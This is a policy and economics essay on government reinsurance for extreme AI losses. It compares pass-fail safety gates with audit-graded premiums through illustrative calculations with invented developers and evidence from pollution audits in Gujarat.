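# Pass-fail eligibility gates and audit-graded premiums in public AI reinsurance

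## Public reinsurance for AI losses and two ways to attach safety conditions

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A company that sells cover against hurricanes or air crashes usually keeps only part of the risk and pays a reinsurer to take on the rest, so that one terrible year does not bankrupt it. Governments have taken the reinsurer's place for a few kinds of loss. The United States has backed the liability of nuclear power plants since 1957 and terrorism insurance since 2002. Britain set up a pool for terrorism losses, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombs in London led commercial reinsurers to leave that market.

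Since 2024 several authors have proposed something similar for extreme losses caused by AI, such as a cyberattack by AI agents that disables a power grid, or a defect in one popular model that harms thousands of firms in the same week. Such a scheme would cover part of the cost of a developer's mistakes, so its designers have to decide what to ask of the developer in return. They could admit only developers that pass a safety test, or admit all developers and charge less to those whose safety practices an auditor rates highly. They could also combine the two, or ask for nothing. As of the start of December 2026, no bill or government programme to create such a scheme was known.

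### The layers, from the bottom up

Insurance against very large losses comes in layers, together called a tower. The developer or its insurer must bear the first part of a loss, called the retention. The next layer is private cover, a policy that an insurer sells the developer up to some limit. If that insurer passes the extreme part of the risk on to someone else, it is called the ceding insurer. Above private cover there can be an industry pool, money that all the firms in an industry owe jointly when one of them has a catastrophe. In the top layer, a government body called the public reinsurer takes over losses above a set level, either from private insurers or from the developers themselves.

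Nearly every AI proposal borrows from the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability. Congress passed it in 1957, when private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay, and has kept renewing it, most recently to 2065. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report led by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), describes three layers of coverage. Traditional insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government covers anything above that. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the industry's share as a retrospective assessment, which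 operators pay after an accident.

In a hypothetical $20 billion accident, insurers would pay $0.5 billion, the operators as a group $13 billion and the government $6.5 billion. In a $5 billion accident, the government would pay nothing and the operators would pay $4.5 billion, though most of them had no part in it. This gives each operator a strong reason to care how the others run their plants. Trout and colleagues hope for the same effect among AI developers, since a disaster at one would hurt the reputation of all.

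They also credit the Act with drawing private insurers into a market they had refused to enter, and with earning the government a modest net income. That income is weak evidence, because no accident has yet reached the public layer, and a layer without losses makes a profit at almost any fee.

CSIS itself raises a more basic question about the analogy. Price-Anderson covers roughly a hundred reactors supervised by one federal agency, and an accident happens at a single known site. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of firms in unrelated sectors with no common regulator. Someone would have to decide whether those losses count as one catastrophe, and which retention each party from developer to user holds. CSIS wants the statute to settle this in advance by specifying the kind of failure, the size of loss and the official who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the dispute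 over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024.

### How much private cover exists

In AI the lower layers of cover are small. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the reinsurer Munich Re limits its policy against errors by AI models to $50 million. AIUC also stops at $50 million per customer, and Armilla, another specialist, at $25 million. Developers can get somewhat more, and OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright dispute, and according to CSIS it is paying from its own balance sheet. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the Journal that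 the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells AI insurance, but the policy limits support his claim.

The stronger argument for a public layer is that AI losses may all arrive at once. Small coverage limits would not justify one on their own, because markets start small. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI tool (the figures are invented). If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, and between 80 and 120 in nearly all years. Premiums of $100 million and a modest reserve would cover them. Now suppose all 10,000 firms run the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that the model fails for all of them at once. The average loss is still $100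 million a year, but on average the insurer would owe nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. An insurer that collected $100 million in premiums could not pay that.

The real market lies somewhere between those two cases, but nobody knows where. Trout and colleagues report that three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, account for over 80 percent of deployments. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report from the research institute RAND, identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different lines of insurance. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against the industry's nine standard criteria for insurability. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three of them outright, including the criterion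 on maximum possible loss and the one on information, because an insurer cannot see which models a customer runs or how well the customer controls them.

Insurers have responded by securing the right to exclude AI claims. By CSIS's count, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state insurance commissioners have approved over 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The broadest exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, covers any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose coverage simply because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI.

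These counts probably overstate the retreat so far. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG, which is on the list, has said it has no current plans to do so. A spokesman told the Journal that AIG adopts the industry's standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to leave those that exclude AI. For now, most AI risk falls under what the trade calls silent cover, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, and insurers have charged no premium for it. The broker Aon puts the silent share of insured AI risk above 90 percent.

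Silent cover has vanished after a disaster before, when insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies following the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bank loans required cover that borrowers could no longer buy, and Trout and colleagues recount that large construction projects stopped and airlines stayed grounded until the government stepped in. They think private markets could absorb, with difficulty, an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that only the government could cover larger losses.

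That last step is the main case for a public layer, and it doesn't depend on today's $50 million limits. A government will probably end up paying for a large enough disaster whether or not it has promised to. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), an earlier paper by the AIUC report's lead author, argues that no government can credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail or leaving victims without relief. On this view, the public already insures AI developers against the worst outcomes, for free and without conditions.

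### Who proposes what

The four main proposals agree that a government should provide the top layer of coverage. They differ a good deal on what developers should have to do to qualify for it, and some barely address the question.

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, comes closest to proposing a gate, a pass-fail test that decides whether a developer may have public cover at all. He proposes three tiers for the United States: mandatory liability insurance for developers of the most advanced models, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for rare, extreme losses. The pool would have a smaller role than the nuclear industry's, absorbing recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe. Developers would have to meet safety conditions for admission, which Stetler calls "adaptive eligibility criteria" because they can change with the technology. He presents the scheme as an alternative to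 licensing AI developers, but it might have much the same effect. If the law requires a developer to carry insurance, and insurers won't sell it without federal reinsurance, then a developer that fails the criteria is out of business.

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a risk-based price instead, with no safety test for entry. The government would deal directly with AI developers, without private insurers, because theirs is the behaviour it wants to change. Every developer that trains a model above a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on how dangerous the run looks, as estimated by a regular survey of experts, including developers. The price isn't audit-based, because no inspector would grade developers' practices. The fees would go back to the industry as matching funds for safety research. Trout argues that existing public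 schemes set prices too crudely to reward care, and he singles out the nuclear fee, which depends on little more than the size of the plant.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, not all of whom endorse all of it. It is mostly about ordinary private insurance for AI agents, and only its last part, a preliminary discussion, covers catastrophes. There it proposes that developers insure each other through a mutual company, with a government backstop above that. Trout and colleagues say a government might ask for security requirements, transparency rules, premium contributions, or some mix in exchange for the backstop. The security requirements could serve as a pass-fail gate and the premiums as a graded price, but the report doesn't choose between them. For private insurers below the backstop, it recommends both, with certain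 standards as a minimum for insurability and test scores used to set the price.

CSIS is the most cautious of the four about timing. It wants Congress to draft a federal backstop now but hold it back until a national database of AI incidents has produced some loss data, because nobody can set the layers sensibly without it. It prefers the nuclear design, with federal money above industry money, to the terrorism programme, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy. It attributes to them a sketch of an AI version, with about $500 million of private retention and then an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS attaches neither a gate nor a graded price to the backstop itself. It separately recommends that governments license private bodies to verify AI systems, and a certificate from such a body could one day be used to qualify for cover. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed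 the idea of these licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS report. That may matter to readers, as may the fact that AIUC sells AI insurance.

None of this has become law. The federal draft that CSIS discusses at most length, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would make large developers hire licensed verifiers. The draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require registered outside evaluators to review large developers regularly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of that draft, doesn't mention insurance. After the November midterms gave Democrats both houses of Congress, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed the likely subjects of new bills as data centers, the safety of frontier models, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security.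 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what the new majority would do on AI.

The closest existing schemes are narrower. The American terrorism programme can cover a cyberattack if the government certifies it as terrorism, and Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018. China is probably furthest along. In March 2026 four ministries issued guidelines for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI, with three pilot regions. CSIS interprets the guidelines as a way to speed up adoption, and its account mentions no link between the reserves and a developer's safety record.

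### Does anyone need a public layer?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover a good deal of AI liability without naming it, and that the small market for policies that expressly cover AI will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

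They may well be right about everyday losses, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy or an agent deleting a database. The cyber precedent is less reassuring for the largest losses. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and the size of a market in a normal year is little evidence of whether it could pay for one event that hits everyone. The argument also relies on silent cover, which insurers are now seeking permission to withdraw. However, the public layer would have had no losses to cover so far. Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that none of the incidents the leading AI companies had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage.

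A public backstop for AI losses can do harm even if it never pays a claim. If developers take less care because the public has agreed to bear the worst losses, the harm begins when Congress makes that commitment. CSIS leaves out this effect when it argues that, if the optimists are right, the backstop never triggers and therefore costs nothing.

### Moral hazard, gates and grades

People have less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss, a problem insurers call moral hazard. This is why some people in government and the AI industry oppose any liability shield for developers. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports their argument that exposure to liability compels developers to manage their risks.

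The traditional remedy for moral hazard is a retention, since a firm that pays the first part of every loss still wants to avoid losses. Retentions work well for preventing accidents but do little to limit their size. Suppose an AI insurance tower had the same dimensions as the nuclear one, with the public layer starting at $13.5 billion. A safeguard that reduced a $50 billion disaster to $20 billion would save the public $30 billion, but it would save the developer, its insurer and the rest of the industry nothing, because either disaster would exhaust the private layers.

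Public reinsurance is not the only source of moral hazard. An uninsured developer facing a $50 billion claim goes bankrupt before paying it in full, so it has no stake in losses beyond its own assets. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Together with the government's implicit promise of rescue, this creates plenty of moral hazard even without a statute. Trout argues that a formal scheme could reduce it, provided the price of cover tracks the risk. Experience with terrorism insurance suggests that schemes without such pricing can increase it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism insurance programme has generated moral hazard, and contrast it with Price-Anderson.

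A public reinsurer can attach safety conditions to its cover in two ways. With an eligibility gate, the reinsurer sets a threshold, the lowest score that passes, and a developer below it gets no public cover. With a graded premium, every developer can buy cover, and the premium falls as the developer's audit grade rises. An audit grade is a score or band that an independent auditor gives a developer's safety practices. A graded premium can also have thresholds. If it is priced in bands, with one price for grades from 60 to 79 and a lower one from 80, there is a threshold at the edge of each band.

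The alternative to both an eligibility gate and an audit-graded premium is a flat premium with no gate, where every developer gets cover on the same terms whatever it does about safety. However high or low it is, a flat premium does not reward care, even if it exactly covers the scheme's expected costs.

### Two invented developers

Developer A and Developer B are fictional, as are all the figures attached to them. Each chooses a level of safety effort, which we score as s, from 0 to 100. A score of 0 stands for the care the developer would take anyway because of its retention, its customers and its reputation, and higher scores measure effort beyond that.

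Effort costs money, and each further point costs more than the last. A's yearly cost is 0.05 s², in millions of dollars. B's is 0.1 s², twice as much for the same score, perhaps because its systems are older or its safety team is smaller. On the other side of the ledger, each point that either developer adds cuts the expected yearly loss of the public layer by $8 million. ("Expected" is meant in the statistician's sense, the size of each possible loss times its probability. In most years the actual loss is zero.)

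The best score for society maximizes savings minus costs. For A, that difference is 8s − 0.05s². Raising the score by one point saves 8 and costs A about 0.1s, so A's best score is 80, where the two are equal. The same increase costs B about 0.2s, so B's best score is 40.

| Developer (invented) | Score | Yearly cost, $m | Cut in expected public loss, $m | Net gain, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 320 | 240 |
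| A | 80 | 320 | 640 | 320 |
| A | 100 | 500 | 800 | 300 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 160 | 120 |
| B | 40 | 160 | 320 | 160 |
| B | 80 | 640 | 640 | 0 |

A's ideal safety score is 80, and raising it to 100 would waste money. If B also raised its score to 80, the cost would cancel out the whole gain. The example gives tidy answers partly because it assumes that a point of effort is worth $8 million at both companies and at every level and, for now, that everyone can see the true score.

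Now suppose the public reinsurer charges both developers a flat premium, P, with no gate. A's total bill is 0.05 s² + P, and B's is 0.1 s² + P. Both bills are lowest at a score of 0, however large P is, because P does not depend on the score. The two developers together save the $480 million a year they would have spent to reach their best scores, but the public layer's expected loss is $960 million a year higher than it would have been at those scores.

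## How a pass-fail gate works and what it rewards

A flat premium gives a developer no reason to take extra care, but a pass-fail gate does, because the developer must pass an audit to get cover.

No government runs such a gate for AI losses, but parts of one exist. AIUC requires certification under AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, as a condition of its private insurance. The SAFETY Act, a 2002 American law, limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products pass a federal review. In 2026, states began to legislate on independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI models against safety standards. Connecticut's governor signed a pilot programme on June 2, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), and California's governor signed two acts on September 9. An Ohio bill would offer developers more than Connecticut or California does. The Ohio House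 of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page still listed it in committee in May, and it lapses when the legislative session ends at the end of December unless both chambers pass it.

### From the standard to the claim

A gate starts with a standard, which can be a checklist or a score. With a checklist, the developer must have every practice on the list, so the public reinsurer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each one. The list might include encrypted storage for model weights and staff who can shut a model down at night. With a score, the auditor awards points for each practice and the developer needs a minimum total, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

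The Connecticut and Ohio texts let verifiers write the standard. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each organization applying to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with its own metrics and targets, and the state's Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five applicants. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* works much the same way, with the attorney general issuing licences. Two developers could therefore both call their models verified after passing quite different tests. That is fine for a pilot that compares approaches, but a public reinsurer would need one minimum standard for everybody, because developers would otherwise look for the verifier with the lowest bar.

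The developer then hands over its evidence, including written policies, test results and incident logs, and gives the auditor access to run its own tests. Impressions are a poor substitute for this evidence. Trout and colleagues report that almost 50 percent of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey were satisfied with how their customers handle AI risk. Only about 20 percent of businesses asked about their own governance of autonomous agents called it mature.

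The auditor reports a finding, such as a score of 64, and the public reinsurer decides whether it passes. Separating these jobs helps because the developer usually pays the auditor. California's SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verifier charge the company it assesses at market rates but forbids any fee that depends on the result. A verifier may still want to please the company to win next year's contract.

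A pass also has to expire, and sooner for products that change faster. SAFETY Act approvals last five to eight years, which may suit an airport scanner. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a developer's agents could complete tasks about eight times as long by the end of a one-year certificate. AIUC requires new tests every quarter.

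Scheduled audits alone are not enough, since a developer could ship a new model the week after its audit. Connecticut's verifiers must have procedures to reassess a model, and if necessary suspend its verification, whenever the developer makes a material change to its training data, deployment context or intended use. Verifiers in Ohio would have to set rules for developers to report new risks from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Under both texts, verifiers certify one model at a time. A reinsurance gate admits a whole developer, including its unreleased models, which can also cause losses. The public reinsurer could audit the developer's general practices once a year, test each new model separately, and extend cover to that model only when it passes.

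Under the Ohio bill, a verifier must revoke a model's verification if the developer stops cooperating with monitoring, breaks its own governance policies or fails to make prescribed corrections. If a verified model causes a material harm of the type the verifier set out to prevent, the attorney general must revoke the verifier's licence, unless the public interest calls for giving it a chance to fix the problem first. That gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict, but it would work badly in a reinsurance scheme. If one developer caused a disaster, another that used the same verifier could lose its eligibility through no fault of its own, when private insurers are most likely to be leaving the market. Connecticut's rule seems better. After a harm, the commissioner may drop the verifier if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

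The hardest case is a claim for a loss that occurs after the developer has stopped complying. Suppose a developer passes its audit in January, quietly switches off a required monitoring system in May, and causes a $20 billion loss in June. If the public reinsurer refuses to pay, every other developer will take the rules seriously, but the victims and the ceding insurer bear the cost of a lapse they didn't commit. If the reinsurer pays and then seeks repayment from the developer, the victims are compensated, but the developer may have no money left to repay it.

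The Ohio bill handles a similar problem in lawsuits with a causation test. A verified developer is presumed not liable. To overcome that presumption, a plaintiff must show both that the developer broke the rules, for example by hiding a newly identified risk, and that the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. A reinsurance contract could use the same test, so that late paperwork would not void billions of dollars of cover. The contract could also pay victims in every case and set in advance a penalty that a lapsed developer can afford.

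The contract would also have to specify when a model must hold its verification. The Ohio presumption applies only if the model held it at the time of the injury. Customers may run a model for years after its developer has moved on, so under the same rule a developer that let the verification lapse would lose protection for models it had stopped monitoring. That seems right for models the developer can still withdraw. But it cannot withdraw models whose weights it has published, so the rule would leave it exposed indefinitely.

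### What a pass is worth

Developers will work to pass a gate only if passing earns them something, and what the existing gates offer varies a great deal.

California offers the least. Nobody has to hire a verifier, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide what qualifies an auditor as a verifier. The companion act, AB 1405, deals with a state register of AI auditors (CalMatters, 2026). The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary and calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. Connecticut's governor had signed that state's pilot three months earlier, although it doesn't start until October 2027.

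The Connecticut pilot runs until March 2031 and also lets a developer show its verification to a court, but only in private suits over personal injury or property damage. Neither state licenses developers or requires a pass for any kind of cover. Both are building a supply of approved auditors that a gate could later use.

The SAFETY Act offers far more, at two levels. The lower level, designation, caps a seller's liability at the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires it to carry. It also bars punitive damages and sends all claims to federal court. The higher level, certification, is for products that the department finds safe and able to perform as intended. It adds a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defence, and a plaintiff can defeat that presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application. Both levels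 protect sellers only against claims arising from an event that the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an act of terrorism. Nobody has to compensate victims for losses above the cap, whereas under public reinsurance the government would pay.

The value of that public cover to an AI developer is harder to estimate. A judgment-proof company gains little from insurance against losses it could never have paid, and a company that expects a rescue gains even less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists both problems among the distortions that push firms away from the right level of care. They also weaken a voluntary gate, since a developer won't spend much to qualify for cover it doesn't value. If insurance is compulsory, as in Stetler's proposal, a pass could be worth as much as the whole business.

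### Reasons to use a gate

Trout's 2025 paper lists refusing to insure, or insuring only those who follow certain practices, among insurers' tools against moral hazard. According to Trout, the size of the moral hazard depends mainly on the policy limit, and no layer has higher limits than the public one. Entry conditions are most needed in a compensation fund that charges every developer the same levy, because only strict conditions or regulation from outside the fund can then limit moral hazard.

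A public reinsurer needs little information to set a gate. To charge less for a practice, such as testing an AI model for dangerous biological knowledge, it must estimate how much that practice reduces expected losses, in dollars. To require the practice, it only has to believe that no developer should go without it. This is an advantage in AI, where Trout and colleagues expect models based on past losses to lag behind the technology.

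A pass-fail result is also easy to understand. A bank, a customer or a legislator can see whether a developer has public cover without knowing what separates a grade of 71 from a grade of 76. Insurers used this kind of signal when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. A gate can also make a vital safeguard compulsory, whereas with graded prices alone, a rich developer can skip it and pay the higher premium.

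Running costs may also be low, because the auditor needs precision only near the threshold. If the threshold is 60 and the audit is typically off by 5 points, a developer whose true score is 80 will fail about once in 30,000 audits. A quick inspection is enough for that developer, and the auditor can save the expensive second inspection for doubtful cases. However, the gate creates more doubtful cases because developers aim for the threshold, as companies in other regulated industries have done.

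According to Trout, critics of regulation by insurance also point out that insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to treat safety as box-checking. This objection applies most strongly to a checklist gate, because passing it requires only that every box be ticked.

### Two developers at a gate

Developers A and B, whose figures are again invented, illustrate how a gate affects the incentive to take care. Reaching a score of s costs A $0.05s² million a year and B $0.1s² million, and each point cuts the expected public loss by $8 million. The best scores are therefore 80 for A and 40 for B. Suppose the threshold is 60, the audit is exact, and public cover is worth $400 million a year to each developer, net of the premium.

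A can reach 60 for $180 million, for a net gain of $220 million. B has to spend $360 million, for a net gain of $40 million. Both join and stop at exactly 60. A 61st point would cost A about $6 million and save the public $8 million, but A would receive nothing for it. B has gone past its best score, since its last 20 points cost it $200 million and save the public only $160 million.

Even so, the gate produces a net gain (the cut in expected public losses minus the developers' costs) of $300 million for A and $120 million for B. The total of $420 million is seven-eighths of the $480 million that a perfectly informed planner could achieve, whereas a flat premium achieves nothing. The gate does this well partly because the pass mark of 60 happens to lie halfway between the two best scores.

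A developer will meet the gate's threshold only if doing so costs no more than the cover is worth. If the cover is worth V and reaching s costs c·s², the highest threshold the developer will meet is √(V/c). With cover worth $400 million, that limit is about 89 for A and 63 for B. With cover worth $100 million, the limits would be about 45 and 32, so neither developer would meet a threshold of 60.

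### When the audit makes mistakes

Real audits make errors. Suppose that the audit score equals the true score plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. About two audits in three then land within 5 points of the truth. The chance of passing is Φ((s − t)/σ), where t is the threshold, σ is the standard deviation and Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a given point. The value of one more point of true safety is

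V · φ((s − t)/σ) / σ

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. Each extra point raises the chance of passing a little, and the developer values that at V times the increase.

| True score (threshold 60) | Chance of passing | Reward for one more point, $m | Cost of it to A, $m | Cost of it to B, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 60 | 50% | 31.9 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
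| 65 | 84% | 19.4 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 70 | 98% | 4.3 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 80 | over 99.99% | 0.01 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

A one-point increase in score is worth $8 million to the public at every score. Under the gate, the reward for that increase is $32 million at the threshold and about $10,000 at a score of 80.

A developer that stops at 60 now fails half its audits, so A aims higher to leave a margin. It raises its score to about 69, where the reward for one more point has fallen to the cost of that point, $6.9 million. At that score it passes 96 percent of its audits. It spends $236 million a year on cover with an expected value of $384 million, for a net gain of $148 million.

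B would have to aim for a score of about 67. It would then pass 91 percent of the time, so its cover would have an expected value of $363 million, but the effort would cost $444 million. B does better by giving up the cover and making no effort, so its score falls to 0. Unless the law also stops it from operating, its models stay on the market with the risk they had under a flat premium. In practice, a government might not let such a company go without help.

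Audit error therefore makes the strong developer, A, safer and drives the marginal one, B, out. A's net gain rises from $300 million to $314 million, and B's falls from $120 million to zero. Overall, the error costs more than $100 million a year.

More precise audits would help, but B stays in only if the standard deviation of the audit error is below about 1.3 points. If a single audit's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging about 16 audits would be enough, provided their errors are independent. That is doubtful when all auditors use the same tests and miss the same problems.

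The rules on retesting matter as much as the audit's accuracy. A developer with a true score of 55 has a 16 percent chance of passing one audit. If it may try four times and keep the best result, its chance rises to 50 percent, so retakes in effect lower the threshold. If a developer instead had to pass four quarterly tests in a row, A, with a true score of 69 when it is careful, would get through the year only 85 percent of the time. Averaging the four scores avoids both problems because it halves the error.

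Making the cover more valuable also keeps B in the scheme, but B then spends nearly as much as the public saves. If insurance were compulsory and a pass were worth $2 billion a year, B would aim for a score of 71, spending $504 million to save the public $568 million.

### Choosing the threshold when costs differ

With an exact audit, the best single threshold for these two developers is about 53. It is closer to B's best score than to A's because mistakes cost more for B. The table shows the results at that threshold and at higher ones, first with an exact audit and then with one whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Cover is again worth $400 million.

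| Threshold | Scores with an exact audit | Net gain, $m | Scores with audit error | Net gain, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | A 53, B 53 | 427 | A 62, B 60 | 424 |
| 60 | A 60, B 60 | 420 | A 69, B out | 314 |
| 70 | A 70, B out | 315 | A 78, B out | 320 |
| 80 | A 80, B out | 320 | both out | 0 |

A reinsurer that wants scores of about 60 should therefore set the threshold at 53, because applicants will aim higher to allow for audit error. If it sets the threshold at 80, A's ideal score, it loses A as well, because A would need about 88 to be confident of passing, and that costs more than the cover is worth. In this example, setting the threshold slightly too low wastes a few million dollars, while setting it too high can eliminate the gate's entire benefit.

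This argument for leniency depends on the assumption that an excluded developer carries on as before. If exclusion closed the company, the reinsurer would also have to ask whether the company's products were worth the remaining risk. Perhaps a gate should exclude a developer that can't be made reasonably safe at a reasonable cost. The example doesn't include a value for B's business, so it can't settle that question.

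The reinsurer could also set a separate threshold for each developer. With 80 for A and 40 for B and an exact audit, the full $480 million would be achievable. But B's threshold would be lower only because safety costs B more, and developers would soon learn to overstate their safety costs. A lower threshold is easier to defend for developers whose models can do less damage, since it is based on the size of the possible loss. An auditor can also check a model's capabilities more easily than a company's claims about its own costs.

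### Raising the threshold over time

A threshold that is right in the first year will probably be too low a few years later, because safety techniques get cheaper as they spread. If B's costs fell by a quarter, it would stay in the scheme at thresholds up to about 63, instead of about 53. Stetler's adaptive criteria are attractive because they let a gate start low and be raised over time.

The Ohio bill would let verifiers raise their own requirements. A verifier may change them at any time, and the change takes effect as soon as the verifier notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to reject it. This is fast enough for AI, but a verifier that wants more customers could also relax its requirements this way. The main protection against outdated tests is that the attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if the technology has made its methods obsolete.

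A public reinsurer that raises the threshold itself has to be careful about basing the increase on last year's scores. A's score of 69 against a threshold of 60 doesn't show that the threshold is too low, because the extra nine points are A's protection against audit error. If the reinsurer raises the threshold to 69, A raises its score to 77. If the threshold then rises to 77, A moves to 85. If it rises again to 85, A leaves, because the effort would cost more than the cover is worth.

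A developer that expects a high score to raise future requirements will hold its score down from the start. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In Soviet planning, for example, a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one the next year. The usual remedy is to announce increases well in advance and base them on something no single developer controls, such as what published safety research has made possible. But a schedule fixed three years ahead could fall far behind advances in AI, so the reinsurer would probably also need the power to add a requirement at short notice when a new danger appears.

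## Why scores gather just above a threshold

With an exact audit and a threshold of 60, Developers A and B both stopped at exactly 60. Economists use the term "bunching" for scores gathering on the favourable side of a threshold. It can happen wherever a small difference in score brings a large difference in treatment, and it has two causes. Developers may do real work and stop once they have done enough to pass, or their work may fall short and somebody raises the reported score enough to pass.

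Nudging a score over the threshold need not involve fraud. If the pass mark is 60, an auditor who adds up a total of 58 may recheck the doubtful items and find two more points, but would never have reopened a total of 62. The developer will also contest every lost point at 58 and none at 62. Each correction may be defensible, but they all raise the score.

The public reinsurer bears the cost of an inflated score. If each point represents $8 million a year in expected loss and a generous auditor reports 60 when B's true score is 50, the reinsurer carries $80 million a year of expected loss that it doesn't know about.

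### Telling real effort from a nudge

Bunching can appear in a chart of scores as more scores just above the threshold than expected from the rest of the chart, which economists call excess mass, and as a gap just below it. These signs show that the threshold affects the scores, but not how. If the threshold is 60, the gap looks the same whether a developer improves from 57 to 60 or its auditor rounds a 57 up to 60.

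A second measurement by someone with no stake in the result can distinguish real effort from inflated scores. If it also finds scores clustered just above the threshold of 60, the effort was real.

Careful developers leave a margin for audit error, as A did when it aimed for about 69. Honestly reported scores should therefore form a broad hump some way above the threshold, and a narrow spike right at the threshold suggests that somebody adjusted the numbers after measuring.

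### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on nudged reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the likely cost of taking the readings.

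Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the ordinary audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also had engineering colleges repeat 20 percent of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned more.

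The pattern was clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler stacks, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Lower readings are better, so the favourable side is just below the limit. The table shows how many readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings in that range | Independent repeat readings in that range |
|---|---|---|
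| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants over the limit, but 59 percent were over it in the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up readings that would narrowly pass, since the plants had not cleaned up just enough to meet the limit.

The made-up readings hid clean plants as well as dirty ones. Repeat readings showed more plants far below the limit than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a narrow pass takes less work than measuring and documenting an excellent result. Under a graded premium, an excellent developer whose auditor did this would lose the discount it had earned.

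The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all the pollutants, though the table shows that some false reporting remained. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, which rules out the explanation that the reforms simply attracted more honest firms.

An independent survey about six months after the last audits also found that emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because plants responded to the penalties they expected, which rose steeply only far above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10 percent of the time when it was less than one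 and a half times the limit.

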